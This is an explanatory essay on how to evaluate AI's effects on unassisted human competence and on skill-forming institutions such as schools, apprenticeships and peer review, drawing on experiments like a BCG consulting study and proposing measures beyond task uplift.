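# How to Measure AI's Effect on the Institutions That Form Human Skill

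## Why better work with AI does not show that people or institutions are stronger

Researchers usually evaluate an AI tool by giving it to some people but not others and comparing how quickly and how well the two groups finish a task. Other researchers study whether people who work with AI can still do the job without it, and whether schools, apprenticeships, peer review and libraries still produce competent people and reliable knowledge. A tool that helps people finish a task faster and better can still leave them less able to do it on their own, or weaken these institutions.

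*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes such a case at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In the spring of 2024, consultants each attempted two of three data-science tasks outside their usual work: cleaning data with the programming language Python, judging statistical models, and building a model to predict football results. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and was briefly trained to use it. The other was trained to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Among the 487 people who finished, those with ChatGPT outscored the rest by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding, they came within 14 points of BCG's own data scientists. Everyone then answered five questions on related topics without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did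 no better than the other group.

A standard productivity study would have stopped before those five questions. The researchers would have correctly reported a large gain, and a manager might have concluded that a couple of hundred BCG consultants had become data scientists. The researchers would also have missed a change in the users' judgement: on four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, the consultants who had used it rated its chances of success 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

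Five questions straight after the session are a limited test, and the consultants without ChatGPT had spent the same session practising, so both groups may have learned something. Wiles and colleagues can show only that the consultants with ChatGPT were far ahead in finished work but not in knowledge.

### Five terms

*Task uplift* is the gain in speed or quality when a person does a given task with AI rather than without it. Studies usually measure the time the task takes and the quality of the output as judged by independent evaluators, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) collects typical results. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, with gains of 30% or more among novices, and 4,867 software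 developers completed 26% more tasks with a coding assistant. Uplift varies by task and can be negative. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, found that AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked about as hard.

*Assisted performance* is what a person produces with the tool. *Unassisted competence* is what the same person can do without it, after a delay and on new problems. The BCG experiment removed the tool but allowed no delay, so it measured unassisted competence only partly. Most productivity studies do not measure it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points to an exception in the customer-support study: when the AI assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which is evidence of a lasting gain, at least in speed.

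*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is a beginner's failure to gain a skill because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes the same distinction for doctors and adds *mis-skilling*, in which a doctor absorbs the tool's errors into later reasoning. "Deskilling" can also mean a fall in the skill that a task requires, which can happen without the people who do the task losing any skill. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, begin with this second definition but then apply the word to doctors whose own reasoning erodes.

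An evaluator can detect deskilling by testing the same person twice. A beginner has no earlier skill to lose, so an evaluator can detect never-skilling only by comparing beginners who learned with the tool to similar beginners who learned without it.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots arrived. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) takes the distinction from a 2015 review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork. Performance is what an observer can see during practice, while learning is the lasting change that remains after a delay and under different conditions. People may retain little even when they perform smoothly in practice, or a lot even when they struggle.

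Fan puts this in symbols. Let Y be the immediate output, and let K₀ and K₁ be a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use. Learning is then ΔK = K₁ − K₀, and no measurement of Y can supply it. Nor is a positive ΔK enough to clear the tool, because people also learn without it. The effect of the tool is the difference between two changes:

effect on competence = ΔK (with AI) − ΔK (without AI)

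Suppose students who use AI improve from 40 to 50 on a test taken without it, while similar students who don't use AI improve from 40 to 60. Both groups learned, but using AI reduced the gain by 10 points. A school that tested only the AI users would count their 10-point gain as a success.

One reason to expect such gaps is that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder, a pattern that Elizabeth and Robert Bjork called *desirable difficulties*. Students who shut the book and try to recall a chapter tend to remember more a week later than students who reread it, even though rereading feels more fluent. The effort of retrieving, checking and correcting is part of how the skill forms, so when a tool takes over that effort, the person may not learn the skill.

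But not every difficulty is useful. Greengrass separates the mental work of a medical case, which builds the doctor's knowledge, from the burden of duplicated information and bad software, which a tool can remove without loss because it teaches nothing. Difficulty can also defeat beginners who lack the means to respond to it. The same product may therefore help or harm depending on which work it removes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised undergraduates' scores on unaided tests, though the gains faded for students who had it write for them.

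### What skill-forming institutions do

A *skill-forming institution* is a lasting arrangement, such as a school, apprenticeship, peer-review system or library, through which people gain, prove, correct or pass on competence. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) distinguishes an institution, meaning the shared norms and rules of a field such as medicine, from the organisations that put it into practice, such as a hospital. The distinction matters to evaluators because one hospital can close its training posts and recruit doctors trained at other hospitals, but if every hospital did this, there would be no newly trained doctors to recruit.

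These arrangements perform four functions. They form skill, as when a junior doctor works under a senior one and makes more of the decisions as the junior's judgement improves. They certify skill, as when an engineer needs a licence to sign off a bridge, so that drivers do not have to check the engineer's competence themselves. They correct errors, for example through peer review, in which other specialists criticise a paper before a journal publishes it. They also pass on knowledge, as when a new employee learns from a predecessor and adapts those lessons to new circumstances. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to write down and is learned mainly by working beside people who have it.

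The functions depend on one another. Peer review needs trained reviewers, and the value of a licence depends on the test behind it. AI can also affect the functions differently. In the same laboratory, a program that spots faulty statistics in manuscripts may improve correction, while one that does the junior researcher's analysis may weaken formation. An evaluator therefore has to specify which function is being measured, because "Is AI good for science?" is too broad a question to measure.

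### How harm can escape data on individuals

Even if a study finds that everyone who uses a tool works faster and better, their institution may still be getting worse.

Some of the burden of AI use may fall on colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey on "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the person who receives it. The recipient spends the hour the sender saved fixing the output, but a study of senders would count only the hour saved. Among recipients, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. These are opinions, not measured losses, but teaching and review depend on trust between colleagues. Peer review faces a similar problem with volume. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that if AI helps people write papers faster than reviewers can read them, review deteriorates while journals look as busy as ever.

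Other harms can take years to appear. A firm whose beginners need six years to become independent might stop hiring them and give its senior staff AI. Output per person could rise in the first year and stay up in the second. Any shortage would appear later, when the seniors retire and nobody has the six years of practice needed to replace them. A three-month trial would end too early to detect it.

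AI can also change which skills are worth learning, even for people who never use it. Lovén argues that institutions have long relied on competent-looking output as a sign of real competence, and that AI weakens this link by making such output easy to produce. Once employers stop trusting polished application letters, an applicant who learned to write well gets less credit for it, and later applicants have less reason to learn. Lovén offers this as opinion and does not measure it, so the size of the effect remains an open question.

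Effects on non-users create a problem for experiments because they also reach the comparison group. A person's result can be written as Y(a, s), where a is 1 if that person uses AI and 0 if not, and s is the share of everyone else who uses it. A trial estimates Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), the advantage of using AI when a share s of other people already do. The institutional question concerns Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the difference between everyone using AI and no one using it.

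Suppose that using AI adds 5 points to a person's score, and that each ten percentage points of adoption takes 1 point off everyone's. A trial comparing users with non-users would show a gain of 5 at any level of adoption, but at full adoption everyone would be 5 points worse off than if nobody had used AI. If users instead teach their colleagues what they learn, the trial understates the benefit. A *cluster-randomised trial*, which assigns whole classes, schools or workplaces to use a tool or go without, captures effects that pass between classmates or colleagues, but misses those that operate through a national examination or job market.

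### The case that AI destroys institutions, and the reply

Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, make the strongest version of the pessimistic argument. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", which they say include universities, the press and the rule of law. Their argument covers systems that predict behaviour or automate decisions as well as chatbots. They argue that the damage follows from AI's "affordances", the uses that a technology's design encourages, even when everyone involved means well.

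They describe three mechanisms. AI erodes expertise because people hand over the tasks that would have built or maintained it. Staff lose practice when the output is right, and somebody has to find and fix the mistakes when it isn't. AI also weakens scrutiny of decisions. A rule built into software is hard to see and harder to contest, and an institution that removes the people who might object loses its chance to notice that the rule is bad. Finally, AI isolates people by replacing the interactions with colleagues and teachers that teach them to disagree and to respect the institution's purpose. They expect that in universities, students will skip the work that builds expertise, research will drift towards questions that suit computation, and students will lose faith in professors who use AI as a substitute for themselves.

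Hartzog and Silbey's argument is useful for deciding where to look, but its predictions go well beyond its evidence, which consists mostly of institutional theory, examples and workers' self-reports in surveys. They do not compare how many competent people an institution produced before and after it adopted AI. Some of their premises are also out of date, such as the claim that AI rarely produces original ideas. Their point about expertise still holds, and may even be stronger now, because a more capable tool gives beginners more reason to hand over the work.

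Fan's review of experiments weakens the claim that AI inevitably harms learning. It finds that AI's effects on what individual learners can do without it range from clearly negative to clearly positive, depending on how people set up and use the tool. But Fan also warns that these studies don't support conclusions about whole populations in either direction.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote the main reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that the claim that AI destroys institutions lacks a baseline. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with universities and courts as they ought to be, when the real ones were already failing many people. Hartzog and Silbey themselves concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". Perlman also argues, in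 a passage Paul Horwitz quotes in a review for Jotwell, that the alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help for people who cannot pay a lawyer.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that AI widens access to expertise. Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem. Without AI, the more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. With an AI assistant, the lead shrank to 0.14. In a follow-up without the assistant, people who had used it did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17. So the BCG result does not always hold. Part of the education gap did return once the assistant was removed, however. The follow-up also came immediately and used the same business problem, so it does not show whether anyone would have done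 better on a new one.

Evidence from the courts is less settled. Shah and Levy's draft paper on US federal cases brought without lawyers encouraged hopes that AI was helping people who represent themselves. But a sceptic of legal technology points out in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that Shah and Levy do not conclude that it was. An essay in AI as Normal Technology argues that AI will not make legal outcomes cheaper by default, partly because professional rules limit competition and partly because the value of legal work depends on what the other side does.

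Perlman's question is the right one for an evaluator, who needs to know how many people an institution taught, and how well, before AI arrived. This doesn't settle the worry about formation, because a person can get expert answers without gaining any expertise. Horwitz sees the remaining disagreement as one about risk. Perlman would weigh harms against benefits for each tool, whereas Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is grave and irreversible enough to justify precaution. The right amount of precaution probably depends on the institution. A school can withdraw a chatbot next term, but if a trade's last skilled workers retire without training apprentices, nobody is left to teach it.

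## Decide which human skills are still worth keeping

An evaluator who finds that AI users have lost a skill still has to decide whether the loss matters. Few clients are worse off if accountants can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, but many are if accountants can no longer tell when a company has faked its accounts. A test of unassisted competence would record both losses as deskilling, so the evaluator should choose which skills to protect before collecting any data.

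Some reasons for keeping a skill have nothing to do with whether people or machines do it better. A list of only the skills at which people still beat machines would miss those reasons, and it would get shorter every time AI improved. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work between people and machines in roughly this way, and engineers still use lists based on his idea. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object that it treats people as machine parts. Designers can't foresee everything that happens at work, and systems keep running because people adapt to what the design left out.

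### Four questions to ask of each skill

It is more useful to ask why anyone would need the skill once AI can do the task.

| Do people need the skill... | Evidence for a yes | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| to check AI output? | Checkers correct more errors than they introduce | People who review or approve the output |
| to cope when systems fail? | Waiting is costly, and a person could act in time | Enough people to cover a failure |
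| to learn further skills? | Learners who skip it do worse later | Everyone who will need the later skill |
| for its own sake? | People would want it even if AI never failed | Those who value it, or everyone if citizenship depends on it |

The evaluator should define each skill narrowly, as "estimating the size of an answer" rather than "maths", because the answers to the four questions often differ between parts of a subject. A yes to any question makes the skill a candidate for protection. The evaluator then weighs that reason for keeping the skill against the time it takes to learn, and writes down how large a loss would count as harm. If all four answers are no, losing the skill is harmless and the time saved is a benefit.

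The need to cope with failure justifies less training than it first seems to. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that some processes can shut themselves down, while others fail within seconds, too fast for anyone to help. Human skill matters most when a system has to keep running and fails slowly enough for someone to step in, as with an aircraft in flight. People also need to know what the system does. Hollnagel and Dekker cite two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that neither pilots nor airlines knew about pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training.

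No experiment can settle whether a skill is worth having for its own sake, so the evaluator should ask the people concerned and record who decided. Their answer may differ from what managers expect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

### The argument that people must stay skilled to oversee AI

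The reason writers on AI give most often for keeping a skill is that people need it to check AI's work, and their argument goes back to Bainbridge. She studied automated industrial plants, whose designers thought human operators unreliable and wanted to replace them. The designers still needed operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Both jobs require skill, but operators who only watch get no practice. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots and the output swings back and forth. After a long spell of watching, the skilled operator may perform like the unskilled one, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work is hardest.

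Bainbridge also reported a worry that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the professions. Lovett uses the term *validation tether* to mean that using AI well depends on knowledge the user holds independently of it. *Surface validation* means checking that output is consistent, well formatted and plausible, which people can learn by using AI. *Substantive validation* means finding the errors in output that looks right. For example, anyone can see that a program runs, but an engineer needs to understand software design to see that it will be hard to maintain.

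The argument has four premises:

1. AI output needs human checking.
2. Checking it needs deep skill.
3. Deep skill comes from practice.
4. AI removes the practice.

If all four are true, adopting AI erodes the skill that organisations need to use it safely. Lovett predicts that this will happen to whole professions, partly because firms can hire people whom other firms trained, but says nobody has observed it yet.

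### Does AI output still need checking?

Lovett openly assumes that AI will still need human oversight in work where errors are serious. If AI became reliable on its own, Lovett writes, the problem would be lost jobs rather than lost expertise. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) gives the usual reason for the assumption, which is that AI can be confidently wrong in ways that look plausible, whereas a spreadsheet may contain bad figures but does not invent arithmetic.

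The fact that AI makes mistakes doesn't show that people can correct them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lung got worse, and the medical team suspected that the drug was failing. The AI correctly suggested that the cause was lupus, an autoimmune disease. King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of difficult published cases, over four times the rate of experienced physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that the system scored 83% on very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

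The system still got 17% of those cases wrong, and a doctor who would solve 36% alone may not be able to tell which ones. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a human to know which of a computer's decisions to accept when the computer makes them because human judgement is inadequate.

Whether checking helps is something an evaluator can measure. Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the checker corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the checker spoils. If all errors are equally serious, checking improves accuracy only when

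e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the AI is wrong in 17 cases out of 100 and a doctor corrects half of those errors. The doctor gains 8.5 cases, but overruling about 10% of the 83 right answers would cancel that gain. If the AI were wrong in only 1 case out of 100, the same doctor would do net harm by overruling more than about one right answer in 200. Checking can still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much worse than those it adds. Contests between doctors and AI do not measure *c* or *f*, because the doctors work on the cases themselves instead of reviewing the AI's answers.

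In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computer settled whether the proof was valid, but the committee had to decide whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

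In this case, people no longer needed the skill of verifying a proof line by line, but they did need to know what the theorem should state. Douglas and colleagues spent much of their review comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This oversight takes only a few people, but they need to know the subject extremely well. Most professions, however, have nothing like Lean. A computer cannot verify every step of a treatment plan, because nobody has formally defined what would make it correct.

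### The other three premises

Lovett cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute to support the claim that checking needs deep skill. Participants were given biased AI recommendations, and although 80.7% noticed errors, many kept following the advice. Lovett concludes that surface validation worked and substantive validation failed. But these people had already noticed something was wrong, and may have lacked the confidence to overrule the AI. Lovett partly accepts this, adding that checkers must be willing to question the AI as well as know the subject. If so, more training in the subject will not be enough, and an evaluator should record separately whether people spot an error and whether they act on it.

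The claim that deep skill comes from practice has stronger support. Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by using what they know and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. But the practice need not be the old job. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or train on a simulator, which can be very simple if it only has to teach the basics. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies.

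Whether AI removes the practice depends on how people use it. Lovett describes AI as moving effort from producing work to comparing and judging it, which can also teach people if they first make their own attempt and then have to justify their choice. Lovett cites a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors had to engage with the AI's reasoning, and their diagnoses improved. However, the trial measured only diagnoses made with the AI's help.

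### The case for letting skills go

People have abandoned many skills without much regret. Early programmers had to write code that used very little memory, because memory was expensive and a program that wasted it might not run. When hardware became cheap, most of them stopped, and the skill survived in fields that still needed it, such as graphics and high-frequency trading. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) presents this as a loss of inventiveness, but also accepts that the programs run and the code is fine. A college that had kept drilling every student in saving memory would have had less time to teach them anything else.

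Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, turns this concern about learners' time into an economic model. A school divides a fixed amount of time, T, between two skills. AI makes skill A, such as routine coding, easier to teach, but also does that work more cheaply and so lowers its wage. Skill B, such as negotiation, gains less from AI teaching and keeps its value. Peterson compares two planners. The "naive" one sees that AI improves the teaching of A but values both skills at the wages paid before AI spread. The "informed" one uses the wages that AI will bring about. The mismatch is the extra share of time that the naive planner gives to A:

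mismatch = (naive time on A − informed time on A) / T

Suppose a school splits 10 hours a week between coding and negotiation, both skills pay equally at first, and the skill gained rises with the square root of the hours spent. Both planners start with 5 hours on each. AI then doubles the coding skill students gain from any given number of hours, so the naive planner moves to 8 hours of coding and 2 of negotiation. If AI also cuts the coding wage to a quarter of its original level, the informed planner chooses 2 hours of coding and 8 of negotiation. The two plans differ on 6 of the 10 hours, so the mismatch is 0.6.

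If the coding wage had only halved, the better teaching would have exactly offset the drop, and the informed planner would have stayed at 5 hours each. Peterson's main result, that the mismatch grows as AI spreads, depends on the assumption that the fall in wages outweighs the gain in teaching. The model shows how this mismatch could arise in schools, but it doesn't show that it has.

Peterson has only thin evidence that AI helps most in teaching the skills it will replace. He asked 20 educators how much AI would help teach various skills, then compared their ratings for 90 skills with a language model's ranking of how replaceable each would be at work. The two agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.377 (1 would be perfect agreement). Peterson calls the evidence suggestive because the educators were a convenience sample and the ranking reflects expectations rather than wages.

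In an extension of the model, if AI replaces people of middling ability but still leaves work for those with basic knowledge and for experts, students do best to learn only the basics or to become experts, because stopping in between takes more time than learning the basics and pays no better. But low pay doesn't make a skill obsolete. Employers don't pay people just for knowing the alphabet, yet people need it to learn to read English. Peterson makes the related point that schools may neglect persistence because neither test scores nor wages fully reward it.

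### Brookings on borrowed expertise

*Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains depend on people who learned their work before AI existed. They can direct the tools because years of unaided practice taught them to tell a good answer from a bad one. As they retire, people who never had that practice will replace them, and the gains may fade.

Novices gained most from AI in the productivity studies, which seems to count against the claim that users need expertise. According to the article, though, those studies mostly measured routine work, in which AI passes on what experts already know. When consultants at BCG used AI on a task it could not solve, their performance fell by about 19 percentage points. This supports the claim that users need expertise where AI is weak, but those weak areas keep shrinking. AI also helps far less with creating new knowledge than with routine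 work, according to the article, but the Yang–Mills proof is evidence against that.

A more serious objection is that AI could supply the missing practice by acting as a private tutor. The university professor who wrote the article agrees that it could, but sees students asking for solutions instead of hints. That is one teacher's observation, and the experiments in Fan's review gave more mixed results.

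The companion article, Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), models its school policy on how schools introduced the pocket calculator. Schools taught arithmetic by hand first and brought in calculators once pupils could recognise a wrong answer. The article proposes the same order for AI, keeping it largely out of core work in the early grades and allowing supervised use in high school after students have shown they can work without it. Schools would also teach how AI works and how it fails, and governments would pay to train teachers, which the author considers the most valuable step. Universities and licensing bodies would test candidates without AI before certifying them.

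The article gives three reasons to be stricter with AI than with calculators. AI can be wrong where a calculator would be right. It also decides how to approach a problem, while a pupil with a calculator still has to work out whether to add or subtract. And it saves so much work that students are more tempted to skip the learning. More reliable AI would weaken only the first reason. The article offers no trial showing that children who learn in this order do better, and the policy would delay AI tutoring that might help some of them. Schools would therefore do well to test the policy as they adopt it.

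### Three skills, three answers

Mental arithmetic is worth keeping mainly because pupils need it to learn other things. A pupil who has to look up 7 × 8 will probably struggle to factorise an expression in algebra. Mental arithmetic also helps people catch mistakes, since anyone who knows that 48 × 21 is about 1,000 will notice when a mistyped calculation gives 10,080. Neither reason applies to fast long division, and being without a calculator rarely causes serious harm. An evaluator should therefore count it as harm if pupils can no longer estimate or fall behind in algebra, but not if they get slower at long division.

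Only some doctors need to know how to read a medical scan, so the evaluator has to decide how many, and how well. A hospital can find out whether its radiologists improve on the AI by measuring *c* and *f* for its own staff and software. If they spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones, the hospital should stop routinely asking them to overrule the AI. It still needs people who can read scans when the software fails, because a patient with a suspected brain haemorrhage can't wait for a repair. These radiologists could use Bainbridge's remedy and read some scans on every shift before seeing the AI's answer. The harm to watch for is a shortage of people who can take over, and a family doctor who never learned to read scans doesn't add to it.

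It would be worth teaching everyone to write arguments even if AI always wrote better ones. People who vote, serve on a jury or dispute a decision have to work out what they think and why, and an AI that writes the case for them may decide this for them without their noticing. Many people also value understanding a question for its own sake, as mathematicians do when they want to know why a theorem is true. Practice in writing arguments probably also helps people check AI-written ones, although someone can spot a bad argument without being able to write a good one. The parts to protect are choosing a claim, giving reasons for it and answering the best objection. Spelling and polish matter much less, so a clumsy essay that does those three things is not a sign of harm, but a fluent one that the student cannot defend without AI is.

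## Choose the measures and the comparison

Many studies still measure only how much AI improves people's work while they are using it. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which access to ChatGPT improved more than 1,000 students' work on a realistic assignment. A university would also want to know what those students could do a month later without ChatGPT, and whether an employer can still rely on their marks.

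### Six measures beyond task uplift

Any of these measures can mislead on its own, so the last column gives something to record alongside it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted competence after a delay | Average gain with AI minus average gain without it, in standard deviations | Whether anyone could have used AI in the test |
| Training pipeline | Number of people per year who enter, complete training and reach independent practice | The standard for completing |
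| Expert feedback | Hours of feedback from experts ÷ number of learners | What the feedback was about |
| Value of a credential | Correlation between grades and later unassisted scores | Unassisted scores of people who only just passed |
| Error detection | Planted errors caught ÷ errors planted | How often people "correct" something that was right |
| Access | Effect on one group minus effect on another | The change in each group |

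A test measures unassisted competence only if learners take it without AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program and found no clear effect, but some of the learners had AI during the test, so the average mixes learning with assisted performance. Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem in their comparison of experiments by excluding any that allowed AI during the test.

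Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, counted only supervised, in-person exams, most of them on paper. They dropped ten sets of class results because students could have used AI. They had not planned this before the trial, but keeping those results would have been worse. They also excluded grades marked on a curve, because a curve hides any rise or fall in the class as a whole. But the exams were part of the course, so the results don't show what students remembered a year later. *EEF launches three landmark studies*, from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, announces two trials for 2027 that will test pupils one to three weeks after they study. That delay is long enough to detect quick forgetting but too short to show whether people keep a skill they need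 throughout a career.

The *training pipeline* is the sequence of entry, supervised practice and promotion that turns beginners into independent practitioners. Evaluators should count people at every stage, because the completion rate can improve while the profession shrinks. Suppose 100 people enter a trade, 80 complete their training and 60 reach independent practice. A few years later, 60 enter, 54 complete their training and 45 reach independent practice. The completion rate has risen from 80% to 90%, but the trade gains 15 fewer practitioners. An easier final test would also raise the rate. The number of entrants changes first. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report reduced hiring of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, though they cannot yet say how much of the reduction AI caused.

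The time experts spend giving each student feedback is simple to calculate. If ten teachers each spend six hours a week advising a total of 300 students, each student gets an average of 12 minutes a week. But AI can reduce this time without taking away anything students need. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial noticed fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits in office hours, and a student was glad not to go in for "every single minuscule question". It would be more worrying if teachers stopped looking at students' reasoning. Fan points out that educators hand over the grading in nearly half of their conversations with AI about assessment. A teacher who no longer marks work may not notice when a student stops understanding the material.

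A credential is useful to employers if people with better grades also perform better without help. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means grades are no guide to performance. But it does not detect a general fall in standards. If AI adds 10 points to everyone's coursework, the correlation stays the same, but some students who would have failed now pass. Fan cites data from a learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. A certificate based on the unsupervised tests would have made students appear to be improving. Employers also see how people perform only if they hire them, which usually makes grades look less informative than they are.

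An evaluator can test whether editors or radiologists still catch mistakes by planting some and counting how many they find. Counting only the real mistakes they find wouldn't show what share they catch, because nobody knows the total. The evaluator also has to count false alarms, since someone who flags everything would catch every planted error. The best errors to plant are ones that AI has really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Someone has to remove the planted errors before anybody acts on the documents. People probably look harder when errors are common, but at one planted error per 100 documents, an evaluator needs 2,000 documents to plant 20, so most evaluators will have to accept an unrealistically high rate.

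An average gain can hide a loss for some groups. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of research on schools, found that causal studies had largely not examined AI's effect on educational equity. *Verified, not generated* (2026) predicts that AI study support will help stronger students most when students have to judge its output for themselves. A narrower gap between groups isn't always an improvement, because the gap also narrows when the stronger group gets worse. Some students who are offered a tool also don't use it. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that a national programme in Estonia offered a learning app to roughly 20,000 students. By March 2026, about two months after the launch, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. An evaluator would need to know which students weren't using it.

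Using six measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If AI changed nothing and the measures were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result 26% of the time. Evaluators should therefore name their main measure before they see any data. Li and colleagues had instructors choose theirs before learning which group their class was in.

### The stock-formation gap

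AI companies hold large *usage logs*, the records of what people ask an AI system and how it responds. Fan argues that researchers can learn a lot from these logs about people using skills, but almost nothing about people gaining them. Fan calls this the *stock-formation gap*, where "stock" is the skill people already have and "formation" is the process of gaining it. The same person can be using some skills while gaining others, as when an experienced software engineer learns an unfamiliar programming library.

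The Anthropic Economic Index, the largest set of logs Fan discusses, covers more than four million conversations with the company's assistant. It shows which tasks people bring and how they work with the AI, but nobody tests those people afterwards. Controlled trials do test people, but Fan puts their size at a few dozen to about 1,000 participants. Li and colleagues have since run a trial with 7,200 students, but even that was too small to show which of the instructors' 33 types of AI activity worked. The number of trials is growing quickly. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update of the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 causal papers, up from 20 in March.

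Logs also represent some groups of people more than others. Fan compared 670 US occupations by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is being used for. Exposure averaged 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that require little preparation. This suggests that the logs mostly record skilled work, but it doesn't show that the individual users were skilled, because a trainee accountant and a partner in the firm have the same occupation.

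Logs of students' conversations with AI are not enough on their own to measure what the students have learned. Anthropic classified about 47% of 574,740 such conversations as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further discussion. A student who types "solve this equation" may be avoiding the work, or may have solved it on paper and want to check the answer. The logs would look the same in both cases, but the two students may do very differently in an exam.

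OpenAI concedes in its November report on education that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, according to the Korean summary *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). Li and colleagues' results support this. Exam scores rose in their trial while course ratings and engagement showed no detectable change, so an evaluator who relied on course ratings would have missed the gain.

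### Who does the thinking

Besides the output (Y) and the change in unassisted competence (ΔK), Fan's framework includes two things that come before them:

- **The assigned interface (Z)** is how the tool is set up, for example to give answers, offer hints or comment on the user's own attempt.
- **The allocation of thinking (A)** is which parts of the mental work the person actually does.

The interface influences who does the thinking but does not determine it. One student may keep asking a tutor for hints until only the last step is left. Another may do more of the work with a chatbot that gives complete answers, by writing a program first and then using the chatbot's answer to find the mistake in it.

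Fan breaks the thinking down further into planning, generating, monitoring, checking and correcting. A student who plans an essay, lets AI draft it and then checks the draft carefully gets practice in planning and checking but not in drafting. Calling the essay "AI-written" would miss that practice.

Researchers can randomly assign an interface, but they can't directly assign whether the student or the AI does the thinking. Of the studies Fan reviews, three randomised the interface and none randomised who did the thinking. Many of the others found that people who asked for explanations learned more than people who asked for answers, but the first group may have been keener or more able to begin with. Fan therefore considers it a strong hypothesis, which nobody has yet established, that learning depends on who does the thinking. A school choosing between two tutors doesn't have to wait for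 this to be settled, because it can only choose the interface. It could find out which tutor helps students learn more by running a trial that compares the two and then tests students without them.

### Linking conversations to later tests

Fan proposes to close the gap with a study that follows the same students from their AI conversations to their unassisted tests:

1. Students who use an AI assistant for ordinary coursework agree to share their conversations and take a test without AI.
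2. A program labels each turn of each conversation by topic and by which parts of the thinking the student did. People label a sample by hand to check it.
3. The students take further tests without AI on the same topics. Some questions come immediately, some after a delay, and some pose new kinds of problem.
4. Researchers compare the students' patterns of use with the changes in their scores.
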